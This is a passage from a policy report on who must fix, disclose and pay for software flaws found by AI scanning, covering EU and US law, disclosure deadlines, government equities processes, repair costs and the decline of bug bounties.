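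A maintained document-reading library would suit a small team better. The staff would write only the part that picks out the employer and the pay, and could reuse the past letters as tests. So with 4,000 letters a month, the authority should patch now, keep the program isolated, and replace it within the year. It should budget for the replacement straight away, because once the patch works, people who don't maintain the old program will think it's fine.

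## Who must act on a finding

The authority could repair the letter reader because it had the source code and nobody else ran the program. Many findings concern code that someone else controls, and whoever can fix the flaw may have no legal duty to do so.

Suppose a tester confirms that a missing check lets strangers read claimants' bank details. The check could be missing from the eligibility program or the supplier's payment module. It could also be missing from a commercial records system that a software company licenses to the authority and thousands of other customers, or from a small open-source library, maintained by one volunteer, that turns uploaded photographs into documents.

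| Where the flaw is | Who can fix it | Who has a legal duty | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility program | The authority | The authority | Claimants |
| Payment module | The supplier | The supplier, mainly under its contract; the authority, towards claimants | Claimants, and the authority if the contract caps damages |
| Records system | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, under EU law that takes full effect in December 2027; the authority, towards claimants | Claimants and every other customer's clients |
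| Photograph library | The volunteer, or anyone willing to maintain a copy | Not the volunteer, but each organisation that built the library into its system | Claimants and users of all those systems |

### The authority's own code

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain has kept in its own version, requires an organisation to give personal data security appropriate to the risk. It sets no deadline for repairing a flaw, but once the authority knows that an outsider has seen the data, it normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator. A flaw that nobody has used isn't a breach, so the tester's report alone doesn't start the 72 hours. The authority should still check its access logs at once, because an outsider may already have used the flaw.

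In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice decided a case about a similar public body, Bulgaria's tax agency, after hackers had published its data on millions of people. The court ruled that a breach doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove its measures were appropriate. It also accepted that a person's fear that their data will be misused can count as damage.

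NIS2, the EU directive on the security of important services, adds duties for central government and for regional bodies whose services are important enough to be covered. These bodies must have procedures for handling vulnerabilities, including in the systems they buy, and must warn national authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law and many were late, so each public authority has to check its own country's version.

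A city or state housing office in the United States answers mostly to state law. Federal agencies have firmer orders. A 2021 CISA directive set deadlines for civilian agencies to fix flaws that attackers were known to use. In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, required CISA to issue further directives within 30 days.

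### The supplier's payment module

The supplier's duty to repair the payment module comes mainly from its contract. If the contract promises a fix for severe flaws within ten days, the authority can enforce that, but if it promises only reasonable support, the authority can complain and wait. Claimants have no contract with the supplier, so they will seek compensation from the authority, and a cap on damages in the 2015 contract could leave the authority paying most of it.

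A supplier that handles claimants' data on the authority's behalf has some duties of its own under the GDPR. In March 2025 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million after a ransomware attack. It was the regulator's first fine on a company that handles data on another organisation's behalf. A supplier that delivers code and never touches the data does not have these duties. Britain otherwise places few requirements on software suppliers. Its Software Security Code of Practice is voluntary, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, concentrates on essential services and the larger IT firms that serve them.

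The US False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. A contractor that promises security tests, skips them and sends an invoice may have made such a claim, and an employee who reports it can receive a share of the money. In June 2024 the consulting firms Guidehouse and Nan McKay paid $11.3 million to settle a case much like that of the benefits site. They had built New York's online system for emergency rent relief and admitted that they had not finished the required security tests. The state shut the site down about 12 hours after launch because applicants' personal data had appeared on the internet.

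From 2022 the US government also required agencies to have software producers sign statements in advance about their development practices. The White House budget office withdrew the requirement in January 2026 and left each agency to decide what to ask for. Prosecutors therefore lose one kind of false statement they could have used, although an agency can still write a commitment to the same practices into a contract.

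### The commercial records system

The records system's manufacturer has duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, since 11 September 2026 a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The notification goes to a national incident response team and normally also to the EU agency ENISA. The duty falls mainly on manufacturers, so NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* is too broad when it states that "all entities" must now report.

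The manufacturer would not have to report the tester's discovery, because the Act requires a report only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw. The Act also does not yet require the manufacturer to fix it. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027 and include free security updates for a support period of usually at least five years. They will cover older products only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Until then, the authority depends on its licence terms and the manufacturer's wish to keep its customers to get the flaw fixed.

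The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the reporting duty depends on what a manufacturer knows, and that manufacturers need not search their old products for exploited flaws. But the duty continues after support for a product ends, and a customer's complaint can start the reporting deadline. If the authority's logs show that an intruder used the flaw, emailing that evidence to the manufacturer would do more to trigger the duty than a phone call to the help desk.

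The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't at fault, and it now clearly covers software. A product can be defective because its maker failed to supply a security update. The law firm Covington (2025) notes that the damages covered now also include psychological harm and property damage of any amount. Reed Smith notes that the new rules cover only products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so a records system bought in 2019 stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it substantially.

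Even for a new product, the directive would do little for most of the benefits site's claimants, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. A claimant whose account a thief empties would need to rely on data protection law or on the bank. A claimant who could show a medically recognised psychological injury might have a better chance under the directive. The authority can't use it to recover its own costs, because only individuals can claim. CMS's *Transposition Time* says that Northern Ireland has to adopt the directive too. The rest of the United Kingdom keeps a 1987 law that does not clearly cover software.

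American buyers have used the False Claims Act against manufacturers as well. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million in July 2025 to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with software vulnerabilities while claiming to meet security standards. The government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken in. Illumina did not admit liability.

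### A library with one volunteer

The volunteer who maintains the photograph library has no obligation to the authority. Open-source licences normally offer the code as is, with no warranty, and both EU laws exclude free software that its author supplies outside any commercial activity. The volunteer could lose that protection by selling support for profit, which may make them a manufacturer.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets lighter duties for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that support software meant for commercial use. An individual volunteer can't be a steward. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) lists a steward's duties as keeping a cybersecurity policy, reporting exploited flaws and cooperating with the authorities, with no penalties for failure.

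Official sources are unclear about when stewards must start reporting, but the Act's text favours December 2027. That is when Article 24, which contains the stewards' duties, starts to apply, whereas Article 14, on manufacturers' reports, was brought forward to September 2026. TNW gives September 2026 for stewards too. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) mentions their duty beside the September date, and limits it to the extent that they are involved in development. But ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says stewards will use the platform "once applicable".

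Whoever built the library into a larger system has the duty to act, rather than the volunteer who maintains it. If the records system contains the library, its manufacturer must deal with the flaw as part of its own product and, from December 2027, tell the volunteer and share any fix it has written. If the authority's staff copied the library into the benefits site themselves, they must protect claimants' data. They can write a repair and offer it to the volunteer, who may decline it, or switch to another library. They can also pay the volunteer to fix the flaw, which may be the cheapest choice if the volunteer wants the work.

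### How a scan changes liability

A scan produces dated evidence of what an organisation knew, which matters to courts and regulators. In October 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a 2023 attack that exposed the data of 6.6 million people. Capita had known for some time about a weakness in how it controlled administrator accounts. Someone had raised it at least three times, but the company had not fixed it.

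Cisco faced the same problem as a manufacturer. In 2008 James Glenn, who worked for a Cisco partner, reported serious flaws in Cisco's video surveillance software. Cisco kept selling the product to public bodies for years, and in 2019 it paid $8.6 million to settle False Claims Act allegations. If a benefits authority's spreadsheet listed the missing check as confirmed in March and the authority lost the bank details in September, the spreadsheet would supply much of the claimants' case.

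The new product liability rules will make manufacturers' records easier to obtain. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes new rights of access to evidence, as well as presumptions that can help a claimant prove a defect. If a manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose its scan results, the court will presume that the product was defective.

A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a client not to scan code that it can't afford to fix. That advice makes some sense for a manufacturer with forty old products and six programmers, but very little for the benefits authority. After a breach, the authority has to prove that its security was appropriate, as the Bulgarian agency had to, and a decision never to scan would make that harder. Deliberate ignorance doesn't help an American contractor either, because the False Claims Act treats it as knowledge.

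Cheap scanning also weakens a defence under the Product Liability Directive. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available when it sold the product. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. If a model that anyone could rent at the time would have found the flaw in an afternoon, the defence will probably fail, even if the manufacturer never ran the scan.

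Hiring the auditor through a law firm may not keep the results secret under legal privilege. In 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach, although the bank's lawyers had directed the work. A record of sensible decisions protects the authority better. For each confirmed flaw, the authority should write down who decided what to do and why, what protects the system in the meantime, and the date of the next review. It also needs a written rule for choosing which candidate flaws to check first, because a lawyer could otherwise present 800 unreviewed candidates as 800 ignored flaws.

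Existing safe harbours only indirectly help an owner who scans its own code and can't repair everything in time. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses that follow a recognised security framework a defence against some lawsuits after a breach, and Texas shields smaller businesses from punitive damages on similar terms. Other proposals aim to protect researchers who test other organisations' systems. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from Disclose.io, which campaigns for such protections, found that none of ten state bills on advanced AI had a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. Neither the state laws nor those bills solve the owner's problem.

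The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60. A similar rule for software could protect owners that report and repair flaws in their software on schedule, while still letting victims claim compensation. But many owners couldn't meet the schedule, particularly for flaws in code they don't control. A rule loose enough to cover them might mostly reward them for filing reports, not for making repairs.

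### How long a finder waits before publishing

A researcher who finds a flaw in somebody else's software usually has no legal power to get it fixed, but can threaten to publish the details, which would embarrass the manufacturer and help attackers. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher gives the manufacturer a deadline, after which the researcher will publish the details. The best-known deadline, 90 days, comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products.

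The deadline worked well while findings were scarce. Project Zero (2019) counted 1,927 flaws that manufacturers had fixed or that had passed their deadline since February 2015. Manufacturers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. The team published the other 60 without a patch.

AI has undermined two assumptions behind the 90-day deadline: that nobody else would find the flaw in the meantime, and that attackers would need time to work out a flaw from its patch. Within three days of each other in November 2026, Google and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) sets out Google's new terms, and Anthropic's are in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

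| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline now | 90 days | 90 days |
| Next deadline | 60 days from 2 February 2027, then 30 from 3 January 2028 | For reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others |
| Extra time | Only in rare exceptions | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress and asks |
| Delay after a patch | None | Usually 30 days before full technical details |
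| Flaw already under attack | Handled under a separate Google policy | 7 days, with 7 more on request |

The two policies differ most in how long they withhold details after a patch. Project Zero used to hold them back for up to 30 more days so that users could install the fix. Silvanovich now argues that attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost at once, so secrecy gives users a false sense of safety. Anthropic has kept a delay but cut it from 45 days to 30. If a manufacturer released a patch on day 25 of a 30-day deadline, owners would have five days before Google published the details and about 30 before Anthropic did. Silvanovich is probably right about the most capable attackers, but published details also help less capable ones, so the delay still has some value. Neither period would be long enough for a hospital that takes more than a year to install a patch.

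Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about severity. Anthropic gives maintainers longer to fix lesser flaws and generally accepts the maintainer's rating if the two differ. Project Zero reports only substantial flaws but ignores severity when setting deadlines, because attackers are just as likely to find a minor flaw as a serious one. Some manufacturers told Google that a strict deadline would push them to fix the flaws it reports before worse ones from other sources. A supplier could likewise put off fixing a flaw reported by the benefits authority if others threaten to publish theirs. Publishing the details of a hole in the payment module would mainly endanger the authority's own claimants, so the authority needs a repair deadline in the contract.

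Short deadlines are harder to keep when findings arrive in bulk. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in targets where it used to find a few a year, and that negotiating over each one has become unmanageable. The team's deadline will no longer depend on whether a flaw is fixed. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 open-source projects. At least 1,233 of the reports that outside firms had reviewed still had no known patch.

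Anthropic has struggled to meet its own deadline. In June Garrity noticed ten findings that had passed 90 days without publication and 168 more that would do so within a month. He also found the policy contradictory, because one clause promised details after a patch and another required a further 45-day wait. The new version keeps both clauses with shorter periods. They are consistent if the first refers to the existence of a flaw and the second to its full technical details, but the policy should say so. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) concedes that some high and critical reports are overdue, without saying how many, and gives their maintainers another 30 days.

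The new deadlines do not cover OSS Scanner's unchecked reports or any other AI findings that no person has reviewed. This is fair to maintainers, who would otherwise have to meet deadlines for a list that contains false reports. It may also leave much of the programme without any deadline, because Anthropic sent most of its reports without the outside firms' review. Anthropic also promises to agree on a pace before sending a project many findings, to attach a patch where it can, and to contact an outside coordinator if a project does not respond within 15 days, down from 30. A volunteer's two-week holiday could use up nearly all of that time.

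OpenAI drew up its own plan after the PHP emergency. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes five stages, with maintainers deciding who learns of a flaw first. That choice matters a great deal to owners because a hosting company with a day's warning can protect thousands of sites while everyone else remains exposed.

Contracts can also stop people passing on a warning. Anthropic changed its disclosure rules for Glasswing in May, amid complaints that restrictions on sharing findings disadvantaged smaller organisations. Quartz (2026) quotes a letter from Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, arguing that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. An owner should check its agreements with suppliers and auditors for such restrictions. If the tester finds that the flaw in the photograph library affects every site that uses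 it, the authority must be free to tell the volunteer.

### When a government finds a flaw in shared software

Suppose a US agency had scanned one of its websites in September 2026 and found the two critical flaws in PHP. The agency could have told PHP's maintainers and protected most of the web. But if the flaws had stayed secret, American intelligence services could have used them to break into foreign servers.

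The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Its charter is the U.S. Government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). An agency that learns of a flaw that isn't publicly known submits it, other agencies with an interest argue for either option, and a board from about ten departments decides. The policy favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason to use the flaw, and the board reconsiders each decision to keep a flaw secret every year.

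The risk of keeping a flaw secret became plain in 2017. The NSA had reportedly used a Windows flaw for more than five years, and thieves obtained the agency's exploit. Microsoft released a patch in March, the exploit appeared online in April, and in May criminals built it into the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Many victims hadn't installed the patch, so earlier disclosure might not have protected them, but it would have given them years longer to install it.

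Outsiders know little about how often the government keeps vulnerabilities secret, because the published figures don't include the number it kept. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, reports that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023, including ten that the review board had reconsidered from earlier years. The number patched was unknown. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* adds that loopholes in the process keep some flaws from reaching the board.

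The US government's process for deciding which software flaws to disclose and which to keep for offensive operations may not cope with AI scans. It discloses 39 flaws a year, while Anthropic alone reported about 130 times as many in twelve months. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the process needs to change because AI will find so many more flaws. Daniel knows the process from the inside, having been White House cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama. AI also weakens the case for secrecy, because a flaw that a rented model can find is less likely to stay secret long enough to be useful.

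The June executive order told the Treasury, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and others, to form a clearinghouse that finds and validates software flaws and coordinates the patches. The order doesn't mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Because the NSA is also a spy agency, a company that hands over an unpatched flaw would reasonably want to know whether the agency may use it before the patch is ready. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises for the programme, called Gold Eagle, overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

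CISA's scans raise the same issue on a smaller scale. It matters whether they cover agencies' own programs or products from contractors and vendors, as an analyst quoted by Lagonsin stressed in July. A flaw in a program that only one agency runs concerns that agency, but a flaw in a vendor's product affects every customer, and most of them don't know that the government has examined it.

Britain has a similar conflict, because the NCSC, which helped departments with the hackathons, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. GCHQ published its equities process in 2018, and its starting position is to disclose flaws. The benefits authority has no part in either country's process, so if its tester finds a flaw in PHP, the authority can report it directly to the maintainers.

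The Cyber Resilience Act creates another store of sensitive knowledge in the EU, because manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, even before they have a patch. Sharing these reports helps defenders in every country where the product is sold, but each extra recipient could leak them. The national team that receives a report can delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances. Before they file many reports, manufacturers will want a decision on whether that team should also be free to give the details to its own country's intelligence service.

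## Who pays for scanning, checking and repair

A contract or law can set out who must repair a flaw, but someone still has to pay for the work. AI scanning looks very cheap in published accounts, mainly because they include little beyond the cost of having the model read the code. Checking, repair and testing cost far more, and the money AI companies offer covers only part of that.

### What one finding costs

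Britain's hackathons used £13,000 of tokens and produced 407 findings, or about £32 (roughly $43) per finding. That figure excludes the cost of staff from the nine organisations who worked on the exercise over a month. The findings also include flaws that departments already knew about. If only half the findings were new, each new one cost about £64 in tokens.

DARPA reported a cost of about $152 per successful task in its 2025 contest. Carney's slides at the ceremony also listed total spending in the final as $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. Several systems often succeeded on the same flaw, and a proof and a patch counted separately. The total works out to about $6,650 for each of the 54 distinct planted flaws, or about $8,350 for each of the 43 that the systems patched.

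The higher figures are fairer to compare with Britain's, because an owner cares how many different flaws it learns about. But they are too high for a single owner, who would run one system rather than seven. Spending averaged about $51,000 per system. At that average, each of the 28 planted flaws the Trail of Bits system found would have cost about $1,830.

| Programme | Spending | Divided by | Cost of each |
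|---|---|---|---|
| UK hackathons | £13,000 in tokens | 407 findings | £32 |
| DARPA final, as announced | $359,000 in computing and model use | About 2,360 successful tasks | $152 |
| DARPA final | The same | 54 planted flaws found | $6,650 |
| DARPA final | The same | 43 planted flaws patched | $8,350 |
| Alberta's 2026 budget | 40 million Canadian dollars | 66 applications to update or patch | C$606,000 |

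Even $1,830 is more than 40 times the British figure, but DARPA's systems had to prove each flaw by crashing the program, while some of the British findings may have been unconfirmed. Only $82,000 of DARPA's total went on models. The remaining $277,000 paid for computing, much of it presumably for fuzzing, so cheaper models would not reduce that cost. The total also excludes the $14 million in semifinal prizes.

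Alberta estimated six and a half years for the code review and two billion Canadian dollars for modernisation. These figures are little help in calculating savings, because nobody had commissioned the work and probably nobody would have.

The province's budget is better evidence of what repair costs. Global News' *Alberta to update or patch software after spike in cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Alberta set aside C$40 million to update or patch 66 old applications, partly to reduce critical vulnerabilities it had already identified. That averages C$606,000 per application. At that average, all 1,280 of the province's applications would cost about C$776 million, but the 66 are probably among the worst. The ministry would not say what kinds of software they were or when the work would finish. It said AI might shorten the timelines by up to 90 per cent, but the cost might not fall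 by as much.

### What the headline figures leave out

On a rough estimate, scanning would be a small part of the benefits authority's costs. Suppose a scan returns 100 candidates and costs £3,200 at the British price. Reviewers spend three hours on each candidate and judge 60 to be real. Programmers then spend 15 hours repairing and testing each of those. If an hour of staff time costs £60, checking costs £18,000 and repair £54,000.

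The total is £75,200, and the scan is about 4 per cent of it. The staff hours are guesses, and some flaws would take far longer, as the letter reader did. Even if the staff worked twice as fast, the scan would be under a tenth of the bill. A cheaper model would therefore save the authority very little, but one that produced fewer false reports could save a good deal.

Large companies also discard most AI findings after checking them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects, or about 16 per project on average. The companies did the sorting, which would otherwise have fallen to the maintainers.

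Downtime can cost more than any of this, and the cost falls on people who had no part in the scan. When PHP's developers released their emergency patch in October, the Dutch government portal, several Dutch hospitals and the Port of Rotterdam took websites offline. Denmark temporarily lost a national school communication platform, and Finland's state IT provider shut down government network services as a precaution. EUalive's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026) also cites an estimate by the internet intelligence firm Censys that 1.5 million of 2.6 million PHP hosts reported a version with no fix available.

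The owners of those hosts could not install the free patch until they moved to a newer version of PHP, and code written for the old version may not run on the new one. A site from 2006 might need weeks of changes before anyone could install a patch that took other owners ten minutes.

### Who ends up with the bill

The authority pays to scan, check and repair its own inherited code, usually from a budget set before the scan. If that budget has no line for repairs, the authority either takes the money from planned improvements to the service or leaves the flaws open.

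Who pays to repair the payment module depends on whether the contract treats a flaw as a defect or a change. A warranty usually obliges the supplier to fix defects for free for a limited time after delivery, but the module's warranty probably expired years ago. The authority's annual fee may cover repairs. If it doesn't, the supplier can quote a price for a change request, and the authority has little bargaining power because nobody else can alter the code.

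Disputes are likely even where a warranty applies. A supplier may argue that the module met the 2015 specification, and that the customer must pay for protection against a newly discovered attack because it is an improvement. A contract can prevent this argument by defining any confirmed vulnerability of medium severity or above as a defect. It can also stop the supplier charging each customer the full cost of the same repair. If fifty customers share the module and the fix costs £10,000, a fair share is £200 each.

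Maintainers of open-source components usually have no customers to bill. Robin Bender Ginn, head of the OpenJS Foundation, which looks after widely used JavaScript projects, told Politico that its people were "running on fumes". Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026) includes the remark and a comment from the head of ENISA that the agency also sees false positives among AI reports. When a company scans a volunteer's code and sends the results unchecked, each report costs the company a few dollars but may take the volunteer an evening to read.

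### Credits and cash

AI companies have offered to help, mostly with free use of their own models. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the credits came with $2.5 million in cash for Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. Alpha-Omega is a Linux Foundation project that makes security grants. In August Anthropic added $35 million in credits through its Defender Advantage Fund.

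| Source | Amount | Form | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | Credits | Partners' security work, largely finding flaws |
| Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | Credits | Patching, automation and removing whole classes of flaw in open-source code |
| Anthropic, donations under Glasswing | $4 million | Cash | Helping open-source maintainers respond |
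| Seven AI and cloud organisations, through Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | $12.5 million | Grants | Helping maintainers triage and fix |
| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund | $5.5 million extra | Credits and funding | Training, expertise and community support |

In these two Anthropic programmes, the face value of the credits is about 34 times the cash. Credits presumably cost Anthropic less than face value to honour, and unused ones cost it nothing. The Glasswing credits also went to an effort whose partners include Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, which could have paid for their own scans. Free use of a model helps a maintainer draft patches and tests, but it doesn't pay the maintainer. TNW made the same point about the August fund, writing that credits help projects "that already have people to run it".

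The Defender Advantage Fund at least puts repair first. One of its three aims is to patch live vulnerabilities in widely used projects, and patching was the weakest part of Glasswing's record. Grants go to organisations that help maintainers, starting with a few large pilots, so a volunteer who maintains a project alone may benefit only indirectly.

The cash totals overlap and are easy to count twice. Linux Foundation (2026) announced the $12.5 million in March, from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. These are five companies, since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gave $2.5 million, exactly a fifth of the total, so Anthropic's $2.5 million donation under Glasswing three weeks later may be its share of the same fund.

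AWS describes that fund as money to help projects fix flaws more quickly, and the sum is reasonable for the size of the job. Divided among the 5,087 reports that Anthropic had sent to maintainers by November, $12.5 million would be about $2,450 each, or perhaps three days of a programmer's time. But the grants also pay for tools and training, and many others also find flaws. According to Pulse 2.0's *Linux Foundation*, Alpha-Omega had already distributed more than $20 million in over 70 grants, an average of less than $300,000. At that average, the new money would fund about 44 grants, while Anthropic alone had reported flaws to 680 projects.

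PHP received one of these grants. PHP Foundation (2026) announced in May that it would use the money to form a security team for the wider collection of software built around the language. A month later, PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) reported that the team had consulted 35 maintainers and passed on hundreds of potential flaws. The programme's first measurable output was therefore more findings. The team was also recruiting volunteers, so the programme relied partly on unpaid work despite its funding.

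Some donations cover more than security. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's separate gift of $1.5 million to the Python Software Foundation emphasises security but also supports community grants and the foundation's core work. The Apache Software Foundation put $1.5 million from Anthropic and $250,000 from Alpha-Omega into a responsible AI initiative, which covers misuse and licensing violations as well as vulnerabilities. The initiative will run for at least three years and has a fundraising goal of $10 million. General support is useful, since a project with no staff can't fix anything, but not all of it pays for patches.

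### What public funds have bought

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, formerly the Sovereign Tech Fund, has paid both to find flaws and to maintain software. In 2024 it supported a review of PHP's core, in which specialists from the security firm Quarkslab spent almost two months on the code. heise's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* reports 27 flaws. The review missed the two critical flaws of October 2026, which were already in PHP at the time. Even an expensive human audit can miss flaws that a later model will find.

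The agency's maintenance funding is less visible and may be more useful. Neighbourhoodie's *NH:STA Special Episode with PHP* (2026) describes how the firm, working for the agency, set up automated tools to support PHP's contributors and help keep the language secure. This work doesn't produce a count of vulnerabilities to announce, but it makes every later repair faster.

The European Union wants to copy the model. According to the Sovereign Tech Agency's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey* (2026), the EU and the agency are jointly funding a pilot, and the agency was asking developers until 30 November which projects mattered most. *The EU Open Source Strategy*, from the European Commission, also proposes an Open Source Maintenance Instrument for critical components. In October, neither the pilot nor the proposed instrument had produced a fund that overwhelmed maintainers could apply to.

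### What happened to bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. This made sense when finding flaws was the scarce skill, because an organisation paid only for results. AI has made reports cheap to produce, but checking one takes as much work as before. Suppose a report costs $5 to generate and a valid one earns $500. Sending reports is then profitable if more than one in 100 is valid, so a project that spends an hour checking each report could waste nearly 99 hours for every flaw it accepts.

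Curl ended its bounty in January 2026 because it was receiving so much "slop", meaning careless AI output. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, Stenberg had first tried making reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

The reports then improved but kept coming. Stenberg writes on his blog that a period of "high quality chaos" began around March. Better models arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much ending the bounty contributed to the improvement. The maintainers got no relief, because they now check reports that people submit without pay.

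The Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund that software companies had supported since 2012, also paused new submissions during the year. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that it had awarded more than $1.5 million, with 80 per cent of payouts for discoveries and 20 per cent for repairs. HackerOne, the platform that runs it, said the balance between the two had to change. Node.js' *discontinuing security bug bounties* explains that the volunteer project ended its bounties because it had relied on that fund and had no budget to replace it. Node.js still accepts reports, which its volunteers must check.

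Companies with plenty of money have also cut back. In July GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google had warned in March about hallucinated bugs and trivial reports (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). On 1 October Google stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty, which paid between $100 and $31,337. It said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid, and it expects to give an update on a new format in early 2027. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) adds that the company pointed researchers to its other schemes, including one that pays for patches.

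Google's other bounty schemes remain open despite these changes, and a skilled researcher who finds a serious flaw still deserves payment. But the benefits authority should not offer cash for reports while it has a backlog of confirmed flaws to repair. For now, it needs only an email address for reports and someone to answer them.

### Proposals for sharing the cost

The simplest proposal is to make the finder pay for checking. GitHub and Microsoft did this voluntarily in their pilot, and it puts the cost on the party that decides how many reports to send. A finder who has to check everything will scan more selectively. But real flaws stay unreported while they wait for a reviewer, as thousands found by Anthropic have, and no rule can force an anonymous person with a cheap model to check anything.

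A second approach is to pay for the repair as well as the report. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) describes huntr, a platform that pays researchers to find flaws in GitHub projects and maintainers to fix them. This is fairer than the Internet Bug Bounty's 80–20 split, but it does not address the time maintainers spend rejecting bad reports unless the platform filters them first.

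Companies could also pool the repair work. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coalition has set up a shared incident response team. Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies led by the security firm Chainguard, removes duplicate reports and sends the rest to maintainers in batches, with patches. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) reports that by late June Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and developed over 2,000 patches across 500 projects. Athena plans to rebuild affected projects as hardened versions before the flaws become public, and Chainguard sells hardened software. Owners outside Athena should find out whether they will get fixes on the same day as its members.

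Quintin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that corporations should contribute both money and people. Companies that join the Open Source Pledge commit to paying at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ and publishing an annual report (PHP Foundation, 2024). A firm with 200 developers would pay at least $400,000 a year, and an authority with six could match the terms for $12,000. The pledge is voluntary, and companies that ignore it can still use the same software for free. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, expressed concern to Politico that people "will just not care enough" to act.

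Taxes solve that problem, which is the best argument for public funds like Germany's. These funds are slower than company donations and depend on governments keeping up the payments, but they can support dull, permanent work such as testing and releases. It is probably better for public money to pay maintainers' salaries and for AI companies to pay for checking the reports their own models produce.

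None of these schemes would pay to fix the eligibility program, because it is closed code with one user. On the rough estimate above, every £1 the authority spends on scanning leads to about £22 of checking and repair. If its budget can't cover that, it should scan the public pages and the letter reader first and leave the rest until next year.

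## Whether defenders or attackers gain more from the same scan

Anyone can download PHP and scan it, so the benefits authority and a thief could get much the same list of flaws. The authority gains only from the flaws it fixes, while the thief can use any that are still open. Which of them gains more depends on how much their lists overlap and how fast the authority fixes what it finds.

### What each side has

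Defenders start with more information. The authority has the source code of its eligibility program, while a stranger sees only the web pages. It can test a copy for as long as it likes, and its staff know who should see which file. AI companies have given their strongest models to vetted defenders first. Repairs also last, because once the authority's staff add the missing identity check, attackers can't reopen that hole with a better model.

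Attackers have less work to do than defenders. They may need only one flaw and can ignore the rest. They don't have to agree with anyone on how severe a flaw is or keep a 20-year-old program working, and they gain from every week that a discovered flaw remains unpatched.

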